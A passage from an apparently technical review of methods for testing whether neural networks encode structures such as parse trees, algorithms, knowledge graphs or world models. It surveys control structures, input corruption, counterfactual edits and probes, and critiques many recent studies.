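Syed's main experiments show that graphs can also pass the test. A simulated agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and a knowledge graph contained facts such as "key opens door". In one version, the graph blocked pointless actions, such as trying to open something that can't be opened. In another, it gave small extra rewards for progress. Syed measured how quickly the agent learned, averaged over 30 seeds. The score was 0.39 without a graph. Blocking raised it to 0.69 with the real graph but lowered it to 0.34 with shuffled links. Rewards gave 0.65 with the real graph and 0.45 with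 the shuffled one. Blocking also helped a simpler learning algorithm, and that gain disappeared even when the shuffle preserved each item's number of links.

With blocking, the shuffled graph did slightly worse than no graph. False facts can hurt performance. When Syed corrupted the three most important facts, the graph blocked 82% of the opportunities to pick up the key or open the door. The gap between scores with true and false facts therefore partly measures the damage from the false ones, so researchers should also report the score without a graph.

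In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to propose solutions to 100 problems with battery materials, with or without a graph of 15 to 18 relevant facts. One score was the share of the graph's terms that appeared in the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this score was 0.29 higher with the real graph than with a graph of irrelevant facts, but it was only 0.04 higher for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.01 higher for Mistral-7B.

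A model can raise this score by repeating what it has just read, so a higher score is weak evidence that the graph improved its ideas. A materials scientist rated five examples without knowing their source. Answers with the full graph received 4.2 out of 5 for faithfulness to the evidence and answers without it received 2.0, but the ratings for scientific plausibility were 4.0 and 3.8. The graphs also contained the outcome that each solution was supposed to achieve. When Sourav and colleagues removed those facts, a score for expressing the right kinds of relation fell from 0.58 to 0.44 for Gemini and from 0.68 to 0.51 for Llama, so the leaked outcomes explain some of the apparent benefit, but not all of it.

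### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and this often raises their scores. Here, the structure a model might encode is the steps of an algorithm. A better score after training on correct steps does not show that the model has learned to carry them out.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks to find paths through mazes. Networks that learned from paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. When each training example also included a trace, the steps taken by the standard search algorithm A\*, the figure rose to 79.9%. As a control, the researchers paired each maze with the trace for a different maze. Networks trained this way never wrote a valid trace, but they solved 83.3%. With another kind of maze, networks trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those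 trained on correct ones. Correct traces therefore had no advantage over swapped ones, despite the large improvement over training on paths alone.

In a smaller experiment, swapping a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the proportion of swapped traces approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found that correct traces can matter a great deal. Two researchers worked on both studies. The study used artificial school maths problems, in which a program can check every step, and trained the networks on problems with up to 15 operations.

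| Traces in training | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| From other problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Correct | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct, with the first tenth of the sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the swapped traces were practically useless on hard problems. On the full range of training difficulty, which includes many easy problems, networks trained on swapped traces got 82% right, less than the 88% for networks that wrote no trace.

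Even so, a trace can be useful without being valid. The networks trained on partly scrambled traces learned to write scrambled text, so none of their traces passed the check, yet they did as well as those trained on correct traces. When the networks trained only on correct traces got an answer right, the trace was invalid in 0.5% of cases at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. In about half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, a reader could not see the error without going back to the problem. Typically, a step used the wrong quantity, which doesn't change the answer if that quantity happens to have the same value as the right one.

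Swapped traces may have failed for maths because each step needs a number from an earlier step, and another problem's trace has no place for that number. They may have worked for mazes because the input contains the whole maze, so a network could work out the path internally and need the trace only as room for extra computation. Neither study tests this explanation, and network size could be another reason, since the maze networks were about three times as large.

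### When the real structure beats its control

If S beats a well-matched control by a wide margin over many seeds, the content of S made a difference to the score, but the network may still not encode S. The parser, for example, shortened sentences before the network received them. In Syed's experiment, the rule that blocked pointless actions was also outside the network.

It may also be unclear how much of S was necessary. When Yu and colleagues cut their meaning graphs down to six common types of relation, the average score rose from 87.0 to 87.2. In the battery study, random subsets of the real graph often had about the same effect as the whole graph. The gain from parse trees might also come from one small part of them, such as a marker of where the subject ends. Researchers can check this by using a partial structure as another control.

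The comparison also doesn't show when the structure helped. Parse trees might help a network learn useful patterns early in training but play no part in its later answers. To find out, researchers have to intervene on training itself, for example by shuffling the training data.

A network that writes out the structure may still not use it to choose the next word. Suppose one of Zhao and colleagues' models closes the bracket after "The keys to the cabinet" and then outputs "are". The bracket may have led the model to the right verb, or the activations that produced the bracket may also have produced the verb, making them a confounder. Moving the bracket and checking whether the verb changes would help distinguish these explanations.

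## Corrupting the input to see whether the score falls

Control structures compare networks that differ in their training. Researchers can also take one trained network and, without changing it, corrupt part of its input to see how far the score falls. They may shuffle the words of a sentence, delete links from a graph, or withhold the picture that a question is about. Input corruption is popular because it requires no access to the activations.

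Suppose a model picks the right verb in 95% of sentences. We then shuffle the words before each verb, so that "The keys to the cabinet" becomes "cabinet the keys to The". This destroys the parse tree, since the same words could also make "The cabinet to the keys", which needs a singular verb. Whether or not the score changes, the result has at least two explanations.

| Result | Explanation that concerns the structure | Alternative |
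|---|---|---|
| The score falls | The model relied on the parse tree | The input is off-distribution, and the model does badly on anything this strange |
| The score stays about the same | The model ignores the parse tree | Other cues are enough on this benchmark, for instance because both nouns usually have the same number |

*Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024), a study of shuffled text, mentions that a score might also hold up because the shuffling left the important parts of the order in place. The study notes that researchers had not yet widely tested any of these explanations.

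### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks of image and video understanding, three of them medical. They ran each benchmark with and without the images. They kept the prompts the same, so the models were still told to look at an image. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks.

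These percentages don't account for guessing. MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 questions about microscope images. If each has five options, guessing would score 20% on average. Subtracting 20 points from both scores gives the last column below.

| Model on MicroVQA | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
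| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Asadi and colleagues write that, in every case, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. By these counts, that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro.

The high scores without images are mainly a finding about the benchmarks. To show how well the questions can be answered from the text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. The model could not take images as input, so it could not have learned to read X-rays. Yet on new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the large models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

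Another part of the study provides evidence on whether the large models use images when they have them. The researchers deleted every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on the remaining questions. With images, the three models scored between 67% and 73% on those from MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. Their answers vary somewhat from run to run, but luck could hardly produce scores that high, so this is good evidence that they use the images. On MicroVQA they scored only 15–23%, which is much weaker evidence. Asadi and colleagues designed this procedure for comparing models, and they explicitly do not claim that models never use images.

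They also found that a score can fall when the model has lost no information. In one test, GPT-5.1 answered the same questions without the image under two different prompts. On all three benchmarks, its accuracy was lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt did not mention the missing image.

### Training on the test set

Removing the images shows which questions a model can already answer from the text, but not which ones it could learn to answer that way. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers find this out by training a text-only model on their own benchmark before releasing it. The designers divide the questions into five parts, train the model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They do this five times, holding out a different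 part each time, so that every question is tested on a model that did not train on it.

| Benchmark | Text-only model before training | After training on the other questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The changes come from unrounded scores.) VSI-Bench asks about rooms filmed on video. Most of its questions come from templates and follow patterns that a model can learn. For example, more than half of the answers to its counting questions are "2". MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, has few such patterns, but OpenAI's GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from earlier training.

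Both results concern the benchmarks, since the text-only model is a tool for finding patterns in them. A small change gives only a lower bound on those patterns, because a stronger model might find more. Even on MMMU, the change was +5.4 under a different scoring rule.

Such patterns can make a gain from training look like a gain in understanding. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, and its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1. Without the video, its score rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7, so the gain does not show that the model had learned to map rooms.

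### The dispute over word order

Around 2019, some researchers suggested that BERT had learned to carry out the traditional steps of language analysis, including parsing. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, proposed a simpler explanation, that such models mostly learn which words occur together. They shuffled the words within every sentence of a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, so that no word stayed in its place. Then they trained RoBERTa from scratch on the shuffled text and fine-tuned it separately on a range of language tasks, with the words in their normal order.

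On average, the network trained on shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower than one trained on normal text. A second network, trained on words drawn at random from the whole collection, scored 18 points lower than the one trained on normal text. Drawing words at random destroys the information about which words occur together, which shuffling a sentence preserves. Sinha and colleagues concluded that this information explained most of RoBERTa's success.

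A network trained on normal text, but given no information about the position of each word, scored 77.6% on judging whether a passage answers a question, compared with 89.1% for the network trained on shuffled sentences. Positions seemed to matter even when the word order was random. Part of the reason may be that a network without positions cannot learn word order in the later training either.

*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) replied that information about the original order had survived the shuffling. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces before processing them. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order, and the network could learn from them which positions were adjacent. The paper also cites a study of human brains in which mildly shuffled sentences produced about the same response as normal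 ones, as long as related words stayed close together.

The original study itself contained evidence that word order matters. On a version of Linzen and colleagues' agreement sentences where guessing would score 50%, normal training gave 91.2% and training on shuffled text gave 59.0%. The small average loss on the other tasks had hidden the loss of most of this ability. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in the later training too, scores fell noticeably on most tasks, so the later training had apparently been teaching the networks at least some of the word order they needed.

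Both sides were partly right. The tasks needed less word order than people had assumed, and the networks had learned more about word order than the shuffling suggested. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), published the same year as the original study, found that an unordered collection of words carries almost as much information as the sentence. It describes this as a result about language as much as about models.

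A capable model might also put shuffled words back in order before using them. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to restore scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which normally have only one correct order. None scored above about 31% when answering directly, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 62% when it reasoned step by step. For a model that reasons, shuffling may therefore make a structure harder to recover without removing it.

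### Shortcuts and memorised answers

Current models can also answer a damaged question by recognising it from their training data. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether eight large language models do this. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The keys are not on the table" contradicts "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

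Without their nouns, these sentences become "The are not on the" and "The to the are on the". A person could not say what they are about, but "not" is still there. The people who wrote MNLI, a well-known benchmark of this kind, often used negation to create contradictions, so "not" is a good clue to the answer. The designers of ANLI, a later benchmark, tried to exclude such clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured the share of above-chance accuracy that survived a corruption:

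$$R = 100 \times \frac{\text{corrupted score} - \text{chance}}{\text{normal score} - \text{chance}}$$

When the nouns were removed, the models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

Some of the fall came from how unusual the input was. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of normal MNLI questions and 87% of those without nouns. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. Correcting for its preference for one answer raised the figure to 49%. More than a third of the apparent loss therefore came from a change in how the model answered, not from a loss of the information it needed.

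To distinguish shortcuts from memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new questions from Wikipedia text dated after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Language models that were not being tested wrote most of the second sentences, some in MNLI's style and some with instructions to avoid its clues. Volunteers then checked the answers. If the models had coped with MNLI by remembering it, memory should not help them on new questions in the same style.

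| What remained of the new questions | R with MNLI-style clues | R without those clues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The first row supports the shortcut explanation, but the MNLI-style questions might simply have been easier to answer from fragments. The second row is evidence against that, because keeping only nouns and verbs, which deletes "not" and similar words, reversed the advantage of the MNLI-style questions in all seven models tested this way.

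The evidence is limited because most of the new questions were each checked by only one volunteer, and the two sets differed in other ways besides their clues, including length. Models with secret training data may also have memorised some of MNLI itself. But the finding is again mostly about the benchmark. All eight models scored 93–98% on undamaged questions without the clues, so they could make the inference when no shortcut was available.

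A model may also keep its score because it learned the answer in training. In a benchmark of yes/no questions about biomedicine, models kept 64–89% of their above-chance score without the passages containing the evidence. A simple classifier could not predict the answers from the questions' wording, so the models had most likely learned the biology in training.

### Shuffled video frames

Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested six systems that translate sign language from video by corrupting their input in several ways. The usual score for this task, BLEU-4, measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. When random noise replaced the visual signal, no system scored above 1.2 points. Scores were several times higher than that when the frames were in random order, or when the signer's hands and face were both hidden.

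On a German benchmark, five of the systems kept about 7.3 points with hands and face hidden, while only 2.5 points separated the best of the six systems from the worst on normal video. Ranum and colleagues describe the remaining score as what a system gets while reading none of the signing. That claim is too strong, because if those points came only from knowledge of German, the systems should have kept them when they received noise. Perhaps the signers' arms still conveyed some information, or perhaps the noise was so unlike normal video that the systems stopped working properly. It is safer to conclude that a lead of a point or two on this metric and benchmark is little evidence that one system understands signing better than another.

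### Rewiring a citation graph

Small differences are a particular problem when the corruption hardly changes the score. In *LLM as Graph Kernel*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to sort scientific papers into fields. The model reads each paper's title and abstract, along with compressed summaries of the papers linked to it by citations. One of their datasets, Citeseer, has 3,327 papers in six fields.

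| What the model received on Citeseer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The paper and its true neighbours | 74.83% |
| The same neighbours in a different order | 74.73% |
| Links shuffled among the papers in the local graph | 74.41% |
| The paper's text only (a separately trained model) | 74.35% |
| Neighbours from an unrelated part of the graph | 73.11% |

With the true graph, the model scores 0.42 points higher than with shuffled links and 0.48 points higher than with text alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its gains depend on meaningful links. But they tested it on a fifth of the papers, or about 665, so each paper changes the score by 0.15 points and each lead amounts to about three papers.

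At best, the true graph corrected three mistakes and introduced none. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all three would still go the same way a quarter of the time. The two versions probably disagreed on many papers, and if the true graph corrected 20 and spoiled 17, for example, a lead of three would be weaker evidence still. The reported spread across three random shuffles is 0.01 points, which is hard to reconcile with a test set where one paper is worth 0.15. Even if that figure is right, it does not cover variation between training runs or samples of test papers.

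The fall to 73.11% is larger, with about 11 fewer papers classified correctly than with the true graph, and is more likely to be real. It suggests that the model uses the text of neighbouring papers and that irrelevant text misleads it. It does not show that the model uses the pattern of links. Shuffling links within a local graph changes that pattern but keeps papers on similar topics together, and it barely lowered accuracy. On Cora, a similar dataset, accuracy was 82.65% with text only, 84.32% with shuffled links and 84.87% with the true graph, so about three quarters of the gain over text only remained after shuffling.

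These results also don't show that the model ignores the links. A paper's abstract may already reveal its field, in which case the links add little. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Prompts*, Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write code to look up information in a graph. Deleting links barely changed the model's accuracy as long as it had the papers' text or the known fields of other papers. When they also cut the text short, the links became crucial, which makes this another case of overdetermination.

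Longer texts could also explain why neighbours matter so little on Citeseer. When Finkelshtein and colleagues added neighbours and their known fields directly to the prompt, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 83.4% on Cora but only from 68.2% to 69.4% on Citeseer. Their version of Cora contained only the papers' titles, while the texts in Citeseer were about 15 times as long.

### Fairer corruptions

One remedy is to combine several kinds of corruption. Deleting links and cutting text each gave incomplete evidence, and removing nouns would have been misleading without the opposite test of keeping only nouns and verbs.

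Researchers can also compare corruptions that do the same amount of damage but affect the structure differently. To test the verb after "The keys to the cabinet", we could blank out one noun, either the head ("The ___ to the cabinet") or the other noun ("The keys to the ___"). Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 60% in the first case and to 90% in the second. A blank by itself then seems to lower accuracy by about 5 points, and the further 30-point drop suggests that the model relied on the head, or at least on the first noun. In the Citeseer experiment, reordering the neighbours is roughly comparable to shuffling their links, and the two results differed by 0.32 points, or about two papers. An edit that keeps the sentence natural but changes the answer the structure predicts is an even better test.

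The most thorough way to deal with strange inputs is to include them in training. In remove-and-retrain, researchers destroy the same information in the training and test data, train a new network, and compare its score with the original's. Because the new network was trained on such inputs, a lower score is better evidence that the information was useful for the task. The training and test data have to be corrupted in the same way. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled only the training data for their tasks and tested on normal sentences, networks pretrained on normal text did worse on three tasks than those pretrained on shuffled text. They suspect that the mismatch between training and test data caused this.

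The drawback is that the result describes a different network. Even if the original relied on parse trees, a new network with none to learn from may learn to use word associations instead and score just as well. That would show that the task can be done without parse trees, but not how the original did it. A lower score is ambiguous too, because the original may never have learned to use the information that the new network lacked. The RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues trained on shuffled text came within 0.3 points of the normal one at recognising duplicate questions, but this doesn't show whether the normal one used word order for that task.

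## Editing the input so that the structure predicts a different answer

Shuffling the words of a sentence can lower a model's score for many reasons, because there are many ways to get an answer wrong. A counterfactual input, which is edited so that a model following the structure would give a different answer, is more informative. If the model switches to exactly that answer, the edit probably hasn't just confused it.

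### Changing one noun at a time

For "The key to the cabinet", the head rule and the nearest-noun rule both predict "is". Changing one noun separates them.

| Edit | Sentence so far | Head rule | Nearest-noun rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the head | The keys to the cabinet | changes to "are" | stays "is" |
| Change the nearest noun | The key to the cabinets | stays "is" | changes to "are" |
| Change both | The keys to the cabinets | changes to "are" | changes to "are" |

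Both single edits are necessary, because a model that prefers "are" whenever any noun is plural would pass the first test and fail the second.

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in a single respect. *Learning from Context* (2026) counts a success only if a model prefers the right verb for both members of a pair, such as "The key near the cabinets" and "The keys near the cabinets". A model that always prefers "is" would get half of the sentences right but none of the pairs. To rule out some kinds of memorisation, *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses sentences with up to three attractors and replaces the subject with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs", so a model cannot rely on having seen the subject with a particular verb.

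### Histories and continuations

For agreement, a model only needs to track whether the subject is singular or plural. Games and maps have many more possible states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, designed tests for any structure that is a deterministic finite automaton. Such an automaton has a finite set of states (one of them the start state), a finite set of symbols, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. Some symbols are invalid in some states. On a street map, the states are intersections, the symbols are directions such as "north", and a direction is invalid if no street leads that way.

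The tests rely on the Myhill-Nerode theorem from the 1950s. Two histories $s$ and $t$ are equivalent if, for every continuation $x$, the sequence $sx$ is valid exactly when $tx$ is valid. The theorem implies that the smallest automaton for a set of valid sequences has one state for each group of equivalent histories. We can therefore test whether a model keeps track of the state by looking only at which continuations it accepts.

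Checking only whether a model's next move is legal doesn't show that it tracks the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, where a disc can go in any column that isn't full. A program that picked columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of states without keeping any record of the board. Suppose the first column has three free spaces on one board and four on another. The difference only shows when a fourth disc is dropped in that column, because it fits only on the second board.

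They therefore use two checks on longer continuations:

- Compression: take two histories that lead to the same state. Generate 30 continuations with the model after one history, and check whether it accepts them all after the other, meaning that it gives every step a probability above 1%. The pair fails if the model rejects even one.
- Distinction: take two histories that lead to different states, and find the shortest continuations that are valid only after the first. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts only after the first history. Precision is the share of the differences the model makes between the histories that are real.

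### Taxi rides, Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn, and measured how many of the resulting routes were valid.

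| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on random walks did much better, but it still failed the compression check for half of the states. If the check had used continuations of a single turn, the network would have scored 100%.

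Compression is a strict test, since one error in 30 long continuations is enough to fail. To see whether occasional random errors could explain the results, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, and it contained streets with physically impossible directions. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. This is evidence that the network's errors were not random, but the network could still have made them by losing track of the taxi's position on a correct map.

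The same tests gave very different results for two networks that earlier researchers had trained on Othello. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's moves, the championship-trained network produced valid games 5% of the time and the synthetic-trained network 97%. Synthetic games and random walks probably helped because they include many different ways of reaching the same state.

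In the logic puzzles, three people sit in three seats, and the state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored 0.21 on compression. It often accepted a new statement after one set of statements but rejected it after another set that allowed the same arrangements. The highest compression score among the eight language models was 0.53. These models are now more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

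Researchers can also search for the histories most likely to cause an error. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for legal sequences of chess moves after which a network would choose an illegal one. They found such sequences for every network they tested. Such a search can show that a network doesn't always follow the rules, but not how often it breaks them in ordinary games.

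### Learning a new task from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, change the task as well as the input. They reason that a model that has learned a structure should rely on it when generalising from little data. They call their test an inductive bias probe, although it uses the model's predictions, not its activations.

Suppose a counter starts at the left end of a row of five squares. The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second square. The test works as follows:

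1. Give each square a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune the model to predict the label from the history, using 100 examples.
3. Record its predictions for histories that were not among the examples.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original model each time.

If the model generalises by square, its predictions for two histories that lead to the same square should always match, whatever the labels were. Its predictions for histories that lead to different squares should often differ. Accuracy would be the wrong measure because the examples may not include every square, and a missing square has no correct label.

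On Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 for treating move histories that lead to the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks, so training on games had not taught the network to generalise according to the board. Networks of all five types tested were more likely to confuse two boards if the same next moves were legal on both, which makes sense because they were trained to predict moves.

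The best-known result concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force and then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. For comparison, a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time, so the task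 was feasible.

This is good evidence that the network did not generalise by Newton's law. It is weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, even when the predictions are merely bad. The input format may also partly explain the failure. A network can hardly compute the force without accurate distances, and this one received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication of which were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned only a rough map of these symbols, from which positions could be recovered with an R² of 0.86.

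### Graph networks and unseen patterns

Sometimes the structure predicts that an edit will make no difference. PATTERN is a benchmark for graph networks, which are neural networks that process items and the links between them. Each graph contains a smaller graph, the pattern, and the task is to label the items that belong to it. A network that has learned to find patterns in general should do about as well on new patterns.

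In October 2026, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi pointed out in *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* that the benchmark uses the same 100 patterns for training and testing. They trained five published networks and tested them on new graphs, some with the old patterns and some with new ones. They also tested a program that only looks up the training patterns, and a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that uses counts of links around each item.

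| Method | Official test | New graphs, old patterns | New graphs, new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of training patterns | 96.6 | 96.9 | 50.6 |
| PPGT | 90.7 | 90.5 | 82.4 |
| GRASS | 90.4 | 90.2 | 81.9 |
| CKGConv | 88.5 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| GRIT | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.7 |
| GatedGCN-PE | 86.7 | 86.6 | 86.2 |
| Logistic regression | 86.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |

The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing would give 50. The middle column is a control showing that the new graphs were not inherently harder. The two best networks on the official test were the two worst on new patterns. Each lost 8.1 points even when the new patterns were the same size as the old ones, so much of their lead came from having seen the patterns before.

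Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi then trained CKGConv with a different pattern in every graph. Its score on new patterns rose by about two points, to 86.5. Part of this gain may have come from shorter training, a confound they acknowledge. They saved each network at the point in training where it did best on a separate set of graphs, whose patterns were now also new. As a result, the saved networks had trained for roughly 40 to 60 passes through the data, compared with 135 to 185 for the original ones.

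To separate the two causes, they trained CKGConv on three new collections of 100 patterns, reusing each pattern as the benchmark does. They compared these networks, after the same number of passes, with the ones trained without repeated patterns. The networks trained on reused patterns already scored 0.4 to 1.2 points lower on the official test, which contained patterns that neither group had been trained on. Training length therefore cannot explain the whole difference, though it probably explains some of it. In the one case they checked, much longer training also lowered the score of a network trained without repeated patterns by about 0.6 points.

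### How counterfactual inputs can mislead

An edit may change more than intended. If we change "keys" to "key" in "The keys that are in the cabinet", the "are" becomes ungrammatical, and a model that still prefers a plural verb afterwards may be responding to that "are". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) warns that inserting random words, or letting a language model edit freely, often produces irrelevant or unnatural inputs. One safeguard, from *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), is to have a second language model check that each edit changes only the intended property, and to discard edits that fail. But the remaining examples may then be the ones easiest to edit.

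A model may also have a structure but fail to apply it in the test. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify the taxi's position from the activations of the taxi network trained on random walks, with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the position in the activations, the network chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% for a random change. So the network has an accurate map and uses it to choose turns.

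To find out why the network failed the compression check, Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories, including 94 that failed. In every pair, the activations after both histories indicated the correct intersection. The errors came later, when the continuations led to situations that were rare in training, such as being far from the destination after many turns. In those situations, the signal for the current position became weak, and the network confused one intersection with another. Strengthening the signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so the weak signal explains part of the failure, but perhaps not all. The original conclusion holds up better for the networks trained on shortest routes, since the same method reliably identified only 13% and 17% of intersections.

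A model that passes every test may still not follow the structure, because a different mechanism can give the same answers on every edit tried. For example, the rule "agree with the first noun" gives the same answer as the head rule in every row of the table above.

Liu and colleagues found a similar case with planets when they trained transformers on exact coordinates instead of symbols. In a network that received only the last two positions, a probe recovered the force with an R² of 0.999. In a network that received 100 positions, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but a probe recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of 0.998. This suggests that the first network calculates forces, as Newton did, and the second fits an ellipse to the past positions, as Kepler did, although probes alone cannot show that either network uses these quantities.

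On an undisturbed orbit, both methods predict the same next position, so changing the planet's starting point or speed would not distinguish them. A sudden push halfway round the orbit would, because a calculation from the last two positions would soon follow the new orbit, while an ellipse fitted to all the earlier positions would be wrong for much longer. But neither network was trained on such pushes, so a wrong prediction could also mean that the input was too unlike the training data.

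## Reading the structure out of the activations with probes

Editing the input shows how a model's answers change, but not what its layers compute to produce them. Liu and colleagues had to train probes on the activations to tell that one planet network represented the force and another the shape of the orbit. A probe can show only that a property is decodable from the activations, and whether its score shows even that depends on what we compare it with.

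### How a probe works

To test whether a layer contains the number of the head noun, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on several thousand sentences that stop just before the verb, and save the layer's activations $h$ for each one.
2. Label each sentence "singular" or "plural" according to its head noun.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, using most of the sentences and leaving the model's own weights alone.
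4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining sentences.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

$$P(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w \cdot h$ is the projection of the activations onto a direction $w$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the direction that best separates the two groups. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with at least one layer of its own, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways.

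The test sentences need attractors, or a probe that has picked up the number of the nearest noun will score just as well. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov stresses a more basic limitation. The researcher trains the model and the probe separately, so the model's own predictions don't affect the probe's score.

### A network that adds three numbers

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a tiny network that shows that a probe can decode information the network doesn't use. The network adds three numbers and has three hidden units. For the input (2, 3, 4), the units hold 5, 9 and 4.

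| Unit | What it computes | Value | Weight in the output | Output if we set the unit to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First number + second number | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Sum of all three numbers | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Third number | 4 | 0 | 9 |

Only unit 2 affects the network's output, so if we set unit 1 to 500, the output would still be 9. Yet probes can perfectly decode the sum of the first two numbers from unit 1 and the third number from unit 3. These results would seem to confirm that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third, as a person might.

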